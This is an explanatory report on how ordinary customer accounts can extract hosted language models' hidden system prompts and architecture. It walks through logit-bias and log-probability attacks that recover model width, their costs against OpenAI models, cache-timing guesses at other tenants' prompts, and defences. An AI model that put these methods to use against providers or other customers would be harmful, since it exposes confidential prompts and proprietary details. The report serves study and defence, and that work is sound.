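# Extracting System Prompts and Model Architecture from Hosted Language Models through Ordinary Customer Accounts

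## What a customer account can observe and what all customers share

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers. Customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, but they never receive a copy of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both work this way. Customers have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals.

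Providers keep the system prompt and the model's architecture behind that interface, and outsiders often want both. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the provider or an application builder places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. The architecture is the model's size and structure. Both tend to be the same for many customers, so a person who works out either one through a single account may also have learned something about other customers' service. How widely the finding applies depends on how the service works.

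### How providers sell access

The simplest kind of customer account gives access to an app. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list free plans, paid plans for individuals, and plans for companies and universities. Many software vendors also offer trial licences, which give access to a product for a limited time at little or no cost. Developers instead use an API key, a secret string that their program sends with every request so that the provider can bill the right customer.

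Customers can also reach a model through a reseller. Anthropic, for instance, offers its Claude models both directly and through cloud platforms, and many software firms build an assistant on a provider's API and sell per-user access to it. A law firm may therefore pay for a contract assistant without having an account with the company whose model writes the answers.

However customers buy access, each becomes a tenant, with a separate account or organisation on a service that many customers share. A company with five hundred seats is one tenant, and so is a student with an API key.

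### What happens to a request

When a user submits a question, the service first adds a hidden system prompt to it. It then splits the combined text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. The system prompt sets the assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing, according to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked prompts. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 system prompts, some synthetic and some from commercial services. The simplest were about 100 tokens long, and the commercial ones were 4,000 or more.

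The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes this last step as a multiplication. The model reduces the input to a list of *h* numbers, then multiplies that list by a large table of learned values to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length *h* is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and is far smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Wider models often have more parameters, or learned values, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

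A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(logit of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

Suppose a model has only three tokens, with logits (raw scores) of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logarithms of those probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Some APIs return these log probabilities, which differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits and so reveal the logits up to an additive constant. Some APIs also offer a logit bias, which lets the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. In this example, a bias of +1 on the middle token would make it as likely as the first.

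The service draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

Users do not always see everything the model writes. Li and colleagues describe the visible output as *y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | *θ*)), where *x* is the user's query, *θ* the system prompt and *f* a filter between the model and the screen. In a plain chatbot, *f* changes nothing. In an agent, a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a calendar, *f* may remove the reasoning and tool logs and show only the final action. When Li and colleagues tested such a filter, system prompt extraction became less accurate.

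### Three layers of hidden instruction

The hidden text usually has more than one author, and the difference matters a great deal for what one customer can learn about another.

The provider writes the outermost layer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, reserves "system" messages for OpenAI and warns that developers may not know these messages exist. In August 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reported a small test of this in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025). He asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, using a system prompt that contained only an instruction to answer in French. The model replied in French with the right date. A trained model contains no clock, so text outside Willison's control very probably supplied the date. The test does not show what else that text contained.

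Some other provider text is publicly documented. Anthropic's 2025 documentation told developers that the company adds a special system prompt whenever they connect tools to Claude, and listed how many tokens this uses for each model. Anthropic also publishes a core prompt for its own apps, but its *System prompts* page states that this is only one version. Chats with web search turned on use other versions that the page omits, and updates to the app prompt do not apply to the API.

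A provider's rules need not appear in the prompt. OpenAI trains its models to follow the principles in its Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. A customer who recovered the entire system prompt would still not have all the rules that shape the answers.

The application builder writes the next layer, which the application prepends to every user's query. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares this text to the core program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the engine that runs it. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes the same step for custom GPTs, the assistants that ChatGPT users can build and share. The builder's text is a shared property, meaning that it is the same for all of the builder's customers,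 so seeing it in one account reveals it for the others.

The customer's own settings come last. An administrator may set a house style, name internal documents or forbid a topic, and individual users may choose a tone. The service adds this text only to that customer's requests.

OpenAI and most academic authors sort these layers by authority. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives the example that an instruction to avoid content about real public figures should override a pupil's request for an essay on Taylor Swift. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) places the instructions of people who build custom GPTs at the bottom of the hierarchy, below layers that these builders can neither inspect nor change. For leakage, an instruction's authority matters less than how many users it reaches. A custom GPT with little authority may have a hundred thousand users, and its instructions can leak to any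 of them.

### From one's own account to other people's

Most claims about extraction through customer accounts rely on the assumption that a property someone observes in their own tenant is common to all tenants, and therefore holds in somebody else's. This conclusion can be wrong even when the observation is accurate, because nothing inside a single account shows which of its properties are shared.

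There are good reasons to expect customers to share a lot. Width and parameter count are properties of the model's learned values, and no customer setting changes them. For system prompts, the reason is the saving from prompt caching. Many services store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. Yan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Mirage* that reuse works only for text that is identical from the first token. If a builder put each customer's name in the opening line, the service could not reuse the computation for anything after the name across customers. Builders who want the saving therefore have a reason to put the common text first and the customer's text after it.

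Still, two customers of the same product may not be getting the same thing, for several reasons that the providers' own notices document:

- Providers change models and prompts under an unchanged name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026, and on 22 January 2026 it announced a system prompt update to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant.
- Releases arrive in stages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, it left out free accounts, warned that availability might vary during the rollout, and let administrator settings decide access in some workspaces.
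- Services swap models. Paid ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in its place, so a measurement that began on one model could end on another.
- Some customers buy access that others cannot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two tiers of its Daybreak cybersecurity service for approved customers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* of 9 November 2026 limit Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.
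- Rules differ by person and place. The Model Spec allows system-level rules to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user such as age, and it mentions changes in behaviour that follow from local laws.

Developers can remove part of the uncertainty by asking for a dated snapshot, a version of the model whose name includes its release date. What a customer learns about the provider's layer from one model's snapshot may still be wrong for another model. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a February 2026 test in which a developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. The December 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.2 gave that date, but the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, presumably the real date.

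Suppose a software firm builds a contract assistant called Clerkwell on a provider's API and sells it to a shipping company and a chain of dental clinics. The shipping company's administrator adds a list of preferred carriers. A clerk at the company, using an ordinary user account, gets Clerkwell to repeat part of its hidden text, and a colleague with an API key estimates the width of the model Clerkwell uses.

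| What they find in Rotterdam | Who determines it | Does it hold in Leeds? |
|---|---|---|
| A line giving today's date | The provider | Yes, if both firms' requests go to the same model by the same route |
| A rule to pass disputes to a human lawyer | Clerkwell's builder | Yes, if both firms run the same release of Clerkwell |
| A list of preferred carriers | The shipping company's administrator | No |
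| The model's hidden dimension | The provider, in the model's learned values | Yes, if the same model answers both firms |

The clerk sees a single run of unlabelled text and may not know that the administrator wrote the part about carriers. A trial licence in a fresh tenant would help. If the rule about disputes appears there word for word and the carriers do not, the builder almost certainly wrote the rule and sends it to more than one customer. But models sometimes invent a plausible system prompt when a user asks for one, and two accounts that reach the same model may receive similar inventions. Confirming what was extracted requires the real system prompt or architecture, which outsiders rarely have.

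### Four channels

An account holder can learn about a service from the text of its answers, token probabilities, response times and metadata. These channels expose different properties, and a provider can close one while leaving the others open.

Text is the broadest kind of output a customer can observe, and every account provides it. It can reveal the system prompt directly, when the model repeats it, or in part, when a refusal shows that a rule exists. Customers can also use the text for distillation, which means training another model on it to copy the original's behaviour. They can do this without learning the original's size or instructions.

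Only API customers can see token probabilities, and only where the provider offers them. Before Carlini and colleagues published their work, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this access to recover the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

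Any customer can measure response times. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and Yan and Zhang attribute most of it to queueing and input processing. The gaps between later tokens depend mostly on how fast the model generates text. Longer inputs take longer to process, but the wait is shorter if the beginning of the input is cached. Timing can therefore show whether a service keeps a prompt cache and whether customers share it. Researchers have audited live services for this.

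Timing also differs from the other channels in whom it can harm. Yan and Zhang warn that when tenants share a cache, an ordinary API customer can guess the next words of another tenant's prompt, and a fast reply confirms a right guess. The attacker then obtains one tenant's private text without having to infer anything about shared properties. Carlini and colleagues left timing out of their analysis by assuming that an API leaks information only through its answers.

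Metadata is the information that accompanies an answer, such as the number of tokens used. If customers know the length of their own text, any surplus in the count suggests that there is hidden text and roughly how long it is, but doesn't reveal its words. This method has limits. Anthropic's *Token counting* page describes its counts as estimates that may include tokens the company adds automatically. It also says customers are not billed for those tokens, so they should not appear on the bill.

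### Why providers withhold the architecture

OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware and training method from its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Carlini and colleagues quote both reasons, and attribute the first to the expense of training such models and the second to attackers doing better when they have more information. Google also withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model.

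The commercial reason for keeping a model's size secret is that a rival who knows it can estimate what the model costs to run. The safety reason depends on how much the detail helps an attacker. Carlini and colleagues recovered a relatively small part of the model, and they present its use in further attacks as a possibility. The case for keeping system prompts secret is more mixed. Li and colleagues call them key intellectual property, while Anthropic publishes one of its own.

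### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence. It can show that enough outputs from any model with a certain structure must reveal a particular number. But a proof applies to a company's API only if the API meets the proof's assumptions, and the provider can change that overnight.

Researchers can measure an extraction method's error rate by running it on a model with published weights, or on a system prompt they wrote themselves, and comparing the result with the known answer. That error rate applies to the models and prompts they chose. A commercial service with filters and a longer prompt may behave differently.

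Statistical audits measure how a live service behaves without access to its internals. An auditor sends many requests, times them and calculates whether a difference in timing is larger than chance would produce. A good audit establishes how the service behaved towards certain accounts on certain days, but it seldom identifies the cause with certainty.

Extraction from commercial products tests the systems that customers pay for, but there is usually no ground truth to check the results against. A recovered prompt is more credible when repeated attempts and separate tenants yield matching text, and confirmation from the vendor can settle whether it is correct.

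Tests of defences report how often extraction succeeds with and without a safeguard. The results apply only to the attacks the testers tried. An attacker who studies the safeguard may do better, so a low success rate is weaker evidence than it seems unless the testers also studied the safeguard and tried to defeat it themselves.

Company, government and court records describe what happened outside the laboratory, or what someone alleged happened. A company has an interest in how an attack on its own service is described, and the claims in a complaint are unproven until a court rules on them. Neither source usually contains enough technical detail for an outsider to repeat the extraction.

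## Recovering a model's width from its output probabilities

In 2024, two research teams independently showed that a paying API customer could measure a hosted model's width, *h*. Both used the model's last step, which turns a list of *h* numbers into a much longer list of logits. The logits can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, and a customer who collects enough outputs can find *h* by counting those ways.

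Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested the method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and proposed using the same measurements to detect when providers change a model without notice. Later interface changes made the 2024 results out of date, but the mathematics still applies to any service that returns enough information about its logits.

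### Why the outputs reveal the width

The list of *h* numbers that the model computes for a prompt is called the hidden state. The table that multiplies it, *W*, has one row for each token and *h* columns. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of the hidden state and adds up the products:

logits = *W* × hidden state

The table *W* stays the same for every prompt, and only the hidden state changes.

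A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two might produce the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3) for three prompts.

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit for prompt A, state (1, 0) | Logit for prompt B, state (0, 1) | Logit for prompt C, state (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 7 |
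| 5 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For token 4 and prompt C, the sum is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

A customer sees the logits but not *W* or the hidden states, and can still notice that column C equals twice column A plus three times column B in every row. This happens because the hidden state (2, 3) is twice (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1), and multiplying by *W* preserves such sums. Any further prompt will have some hidden state (*a*, *b*), so its column will equal *a* times column A plus *b* times column B. The number of independent columns, called the rank of the table, therefore stays at two however many prompts the customer sends. This rank is the model's width.

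In general, the logits for many prompts can be arranged as the columns of a matrix *Q* = *W* × *H*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and *W* has only *h* columns, so the rank of *Q* is at most *h*. It equals *h* when *W* and *H* both have rank *h*. For *H*, this requires at least *h* prompts whose hidden states span all *h* dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider it very unlikely that either condition fails, and both held for all the larger open models they tested.

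The method also needs a vocabulary larger than the width, because a table's rank can't exceed its number of rows. Language models easily meet this requirement. The customer doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, which makes the measurement much cheaper. Any set of tokens somewhat larger than the width will nearly always give the same rank.

### Counting directions in rounded numbers

Computers round numbers, and providers may run large models at a precision of only 16 or 8 bits. Rounding leaves a small error in every logit, so column C would no longer be exactly twice A plus three times B. Strictly speaking, the columns would all be independent of one another, and the rank would keep growing with the number of prompts.

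Researchers therefore estimate a numerical rank from a table's singular values, which measure how far its columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The toy table's singular values are 9.77, 1.88 and 0, and the zero means that the columns do not spread in a third direction. Rounding might turn the zero into 0.001. The values would then drop about fivefold from 9.77 to 1.88 and nearly 1,900-fold from 1.88 to 0.001. The largest drop comes after two values, so the estimated width is two.

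Carlini and colleagues illustrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of large singular values stopped growing after 2,048 queries, and the width could not be determined from fewer. They also ran LLaMA 7B at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, and recovered the same width from the same number of queries each time.

### From log probabilities back to logits

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities instead, and only for the five most likely tokens. A customer had to work around both restrictions.

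Log probabilities are a minor obstacle, because for any one prompt they differ from the logits only by a constant. The constant changes from prompt to prompt, so a table of log probabilities can have a rank of up to the width plus one, as Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. The customer can cancel the constant by subtracting one reference token's log probability from every token's. With token 1 as the reference, the toy columns become (0, −1, 0, 1, 0) for A, (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) for B and (0, 1, 3, 5, −3) for C, and C is still twice A plus three times B.

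The top-five limit is the bigger obstacle, but the logit bias setting let customers get around it. A customer could add a large bias to four chosen tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting the top token's log probability and the bias from a lifted token's log probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original logits. Repeating this four tokens at a time covers the whole vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each full output would take 25,000 API calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

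Carlini and colleagues then asked whether the method would still work on a much tighter API that reports only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. Such an API would still leak the probability of every other token. A bias of −1 multiplies a token's weight in the softmax by 1/*e*, or about 0.37. This lowers the total weight, so every other token's share, including the top token's, rises slightly, by an amount that depends on the biased token's original weight.

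Suppose the biased token has a probability of 0.10. Its weight falls to about 0.037, and the total falls from 1 to about 0.937. The top token's log probability rises by −log(0.937), or about 0.065. The customer sees this rise and works backwards:

*p* = (e^(*y* − *y′*) − 1) ÷ (1/*e* − 1)

Here *y* and *y′* are the top token's log probabilities without and with the bias. Substituting −0.065 for *y* − *y′* gives back a probability of 0.10. The weakness of this approach is precision, since a token with a probability of one in a million would shift the top token's log probability by only about 0.0000006. In tests, logits recovered this way agreed with the true ones to about 6 bits, compared with 23 bits for the method that uses the top five.

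Even if a provider removes log probabilities altogether, customers can still recover logits if they can set a bias. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, a customer can raise another token's bias until the model picks that token instead. The bias needed equals the difference between the two logits. The best version of this search that Carlini and colleagues found needed 3.7 queries per logit, against 0.25 with the top five log probabilities. It gave 18 bits of precision, and they calculated that no method could achieve this with less than about half as many queries.

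### What can be learned about the last layer itself

The same table of outputs also gives most of the information in *W*, though never *W* exactly. In the toy model, doubling every entry in the first column of *W* and halving the first entry of every hidden state leaves every logit unchanged. For example, the row for token 4 becomes (4, 1), the hidden state for prompt C becomes (1, 3), and the logit is still 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7. A customer who sees only logits therefore cannot tell the two versions apart.

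Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone cannot resolve this ambiguity in ordinary models, because the earlier layers can compensate for the change without affecting any output. They therefore recover *W* multiplied by some unknown *h* × *h* table. For a model 1,024 wide, that leaves about a million numbers undetermined. In theory a customer could cut this roughly in half, because most models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, and the rescaling is compatible only with rotations and reflections. The computation required grows so quickly with width that the researchers demonstrated this reduction only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

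The last layer is also a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B it contains about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of the model's roughly 7 billion values. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath, because they are not linear.

### Checks on open models

The researchers tested the width measurement on six open models, whose real widths anyone can look up.

| Model | Published width | Width found by Carlini and colleagues |
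|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Five of the six results are within one of the true width. The estimate for GPT-2 Small is 11 too low, so Carlini and colleagues examined the hidden states the model produced for 10,000 queries. At the model's default precision, the states varied in only 757 directions. At a higher precision they varied in all 768, but only very slightly in about a dozen of them. The method had correctly measured how many directions the model used in practice, which was smaller than its specified width.

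They also compared the recovered last layers with the real ones, after choosing the *h* × *h* table that gave the best match. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006. Comparing the real layer with random starting values gave an error of 0.02.

### OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues then studied five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They chose these because they could not get advance permission for any other production models.

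| Model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Outsiders normally can't check what they extract from a commercial product, so this confirmation makes the result unusually strong. The researchers published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had already retired those models, but kept the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths secret at the company's request. They recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and then deleted the data.

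The headline figure of under $200 for gpt-3.5-turbo matches the cost of the instruct version. The chat version cost four times as much, but $800 is still trivial for a competitor.

The ada and babbage data also revealed a design detail. Language models commonly rescale the hidden state before the last layer with one of two formulas, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also centres the hidden state, which removes one direction, but a learned offset usually hides the loss. If a customer subtracts the average output from every output, the offset cancels and the measured width falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this fall for ada and babbage, which fits the LayerNorm design that GPT-3 inherited from GPT-2. They saw no fall for Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm but also has offsets.

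### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues first tested their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and found that the singular values dropped at each model's known width. Between 1 and 19 February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from the January 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They left two tokens unbiased in every request and used the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which copy had answered.

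The singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650, but the authors suggested a width of 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two, and 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. They also noted that any corrupted output would fall outside the model's true output space and add one to the measured width, so 504 bad outputs would make a model 4,096 wide look 4,600 wide.

This explanation is possible, but the measurement doesn't favour it over others. Widths that are not powers of two are fairly common. Some LLaMA models are 5,120 or 6,656 wide, and OpenAI's babbage-002 is 1,536 wide. These are all multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which lies inside the measured range and would fit without assuming corrupted outputs. OpenAI has not published the number, and the widths it confirmed privately to Carlini and colleagues were for different versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. The figure of 4,096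 is best read as an informed guess, with a measured upper limit of about 4,650.

### Detecting silent changes to a model

The space of outputs a model can produce also serves as a signature. In the toy model, any output that begins with 2 and 3 must continue with 5, 7 and −1. No hidden state can produce (2, 3, 5, 7, 0), so a customer who received that output would know that *W* had changed.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, whose developers published many snapshots from its training. They took an output from the snapshot at step 120,000 and tried to rebuild it by combining outputs from each of several snapshots and similar models. This worked only with outputs from the snapshot that had produced it, not with those from the snapshots just before or after or from similar models. Two different models of the same width share only a small part of their output spaces, so a random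 output is very unlikely to lie in both.

A customer who kept a set of old outputs could therefore tell apart several kinds of change:

- If the same prompt gives the same logits as before, the provider has probably changed nothing.
- If the logits change but still fit the old output space, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained some of the earlier layers.
- If the new logits no longer fit, the last layer itself has changed, as it would after full retraining.

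Editing the hidden prompt changes the hidden states but not *W*. In the toy model, a prompt that used to give the state (1, 0) might now give (1, 1), with logits (1, 1, 2, 3, 0), which still equal column A plus column B. The customer could therefore suspect that the provider's hidden instructions have changed, without learning what they contain. However, the test cannot distinguish a changed prompt from partial retraining. Finlayson and colleagues also thought a customer might detect LoRA, a form of retraining that takes less compute and makes only a limited kind of change to a model's weights, but they left the algorithm to future work.

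They suggested a similar use against companies that pass off someone else's open model as their own. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little because the company could retrain the model slightly to escape detection.

The signature is the same for every customer, so one customer's work can serve others. Collecting a basis for the output space is expensive, but one customer can do it once and publish the result. Anyone can then measure the probabilities of about as many tokens as the model is wide and calculate the rest, just as the first two logits determine the other three in the toy model. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of API calls needed for one full output from 25,000 to about 800.

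### What width leaves open

A model's width alone does not determine its size. In a standard design, the number of parameters in each layer grows roughly with the square of the width, but the total also depends on the number of layers and what is inside them. Ellis and colleagues list the specifications of 39 open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are 2,048 wide, but Qwen3-1.7B has 1.72 billion parameters and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion, nearly 18 times as many.

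Much of the difference comes from the larger model's mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B contains 128 alternative blocks and uses only eight for each token, so only 3.4 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time. Models without this design can also have the same width but differ about twofold in parameter count. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B are both 2,048 wide, but OLMo-2-1B has 16 layers and 1.48 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and 3.09 billion.

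Finlayson and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096 and inferred that it probably had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. They acknowledged that a mixture-of-experts design could make the total much higher. The active parameters matter most to a rival estimating what the model costs to run, so the inference has some commercial value, but it depends on the provider having followed common practice.

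Knowing the width does not help anyone copy the model either. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the last layer, and left open whether this kind of extraction adds to the threat that distillation already poses. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harm to providers.

### Restricting log probabilities and logit bias

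After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the method, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities reported by its API. Customers could no longer push an unlikely token into the top five to read its log probability. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt, a combination that would have made extraction even cheaper. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also changed its API, but do not describe the change.

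After OpenAI's fix, customers could still use the slower search, which raises a token's bias until the model picks it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this costs about ten times as much as the blocked method. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI might be relying on that inefficiency, and warned that publishing the model's output space would remove much of it.

The other defences have costs of their own:

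- **Remove logit bias.** Finlayson and colleagues judged this effective, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use the setting to keep a model to a required format or to block unwanted words, and would lose both.
- **Offer a block-list instead.** Developers could still ban tokens, but could no longer make a token slightly more or less likely.
- **Add noise to the logits.** Enough noise would defeat the measurement, but it also makes the probabilities less useful to honest customers.
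- **Limit biased queries for each prompt.** The provider would have to track everyone's queries, and pool them across accounts to stop one person from using several. Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates serious privacy risks.
- **Look for suspicious patterns of use.** Attackers have often defeated detectors of this kind in other areas of machine learning.

Providers could also change the model. One proposal replaces the last layer with two layers and a non-linear step between them, so that the outputs no longer lie in a small space. The second layer would need more entries than the square of the vocabulary size. For 100,000 tokens, that is over 10 billion parameters, more than all of LLaMA 7B has. A smaller change adds fake columns to *W* and feeds them random noise, too faint to affect the answers but strong enough to show up in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues used it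 to make GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide.

Providers seem to have preferred to restrict the interface. Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers now return log probabilities only for the token the model chose, and no longer let customers set a bias. But according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page as of August 2026, the settings a model accepts can vary, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer quotes the GPT-5 series error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

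Other hosts still document the older settings. Microsoft's 2026 reference for the OpenAI models it hosts includes log probabilities and a logit bias from −100 to 100. Weights & Biases, which also offers models through an API, lists both settings too. Some models may not accept them, however, and the bias may no longer affect the reported log probabilities. A customer therefore has to check each model, and an older model may lack the protection on the same provider's newest one.

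The restrictions prevent the exact measurement from 2024 on services that apply them fully, and they also prevent the test for silent changes. Ellis and colleagues can still estimate the width from single log probabilities, though with larger errors and at a much higher cost.

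## Estimating architecture under restricted interfaces

When a provider restricts its API to one log probability per token, or to text alone, customers can still time the replies. Three papers published between April and July 2026 describe attempts to estimate a model's architecture from these signals. One uses single log probabilities and response times, and the other two use only text.

None of the three methods offers the near-certainty of the 2024 width measurement. They were developed and calibrated on open models, and their results apply to a closed model only if it behaves like the open ones.

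### Width from one log probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, finds the model's width using the same fact as the 2024 attacks, that a table of log probabilities has only about as many independent columns as the model is wide. Filling the table is difficult because the customer can no longer use a logit bias to bring up a chosen token.

NightVision therefore sends each prompt many times and records every new token that appears. Suppose a customer does this with the five-token toy model. Prompt A produces tokens 1, 2, 4 and 5, prompt B produces 1, 2 and 4, and prompt C produces 1, 2, 3 and 4. Tokens 1, 2 and 4 appear under every prompt, so the customer has a table for them without gaps. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set. If a fourth prompt had produced only token 2, keeping it would shrink the table to one row, so it would be better to drop that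 prompt. The algorithm repeatedly removes whichever prompt or token has the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain.

The common set must contain at least as many tokens as the model's width, which is usually in the thousands, and most of them are very unlikely after an ordinary prompt. Ellis and colleagues made them likelier by raising the temperature to 2, the maximum on most APIs, which evens out the probabilities, and by using prompts made of short strings of random characters that the model had probably never seen in training. After one such prompt, the 100 likeliest tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one. After a more predictable prompt, they had 95% and 34%.

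In the 2024 work, the singular values dropped sharply at the model's width. In NightVision's tables the equivalent values decline gradually, so an algorithm looks for the bend in the curve and rounds the answer up to a multiple of 128, because most designers choose such widths. Ellis and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings using seven open models and tested it on 32 others, with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters and widths of up to 4,096.

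The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this design makes the pattern emerge sooner. But none of the mixture-of-experts models they tested was wider than 2,048, and narrower models need fewer samples, so the design may not fully explain the lower error.

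The worst errors, 49% to 64%, came from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, but even with a million samples per prompt, the algorithm searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077. When the table has too few tokens, the method gives only a lower bound. Customers who don't know the true width can check for this only by buying more samples and seeing whether the estimate keeps rising.

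### Depth and parameter count from response times

NightVision estimates the number of layers by sending long prompts and asking for a single token in reply, so that the model spends nearly all its time reading. In a standard design, each layer compares every token of the input with the others, and for long inputs this work dominates:

time ≈ *β* × layers × width × (prompt length)² + *α*

Ellis and colleagues found *β* and *α* by timing open models. For an unknown model, the customer measures how quickly the time grows with prompt length, inserts the estimated width and solves for the number of layers.

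They then convert width and depth into a parameter count by assuming the layout of Meta's LLaMA models. With their default settings, each layer has about 13 × width² parameters, and the input and output embedding tables add 2 × vocabulary size × width. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, so its layers have 7.0 billion parameters and its tables 1.05 billion, which matches the published total of 8.0 billion.

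The same formula fails for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048, so the defaults give 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion it uses for each token but far below its total of 30.5 billion. Ellis and colleagues could look up the correct settings for their open models, but they would have to guess them for a closed model.

With accurate widths, the average error on depth and parameter count was about 53% for models of at least 3 billion parameters. Errors for smaller models were often above 100%, because reading the prompt no longer dominates their response time. If the estimated width is half the true value, the estimated depth is twice the true value and the estimated parameter count is about half.

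Some models do not fit the timing formula. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models replace some of the all-against-all comparisons with an operation that takes less computation, so they needed a separate calibration. A customer would have to know that a hosted model had this design to choose the right curve.

### What NightVision would cost

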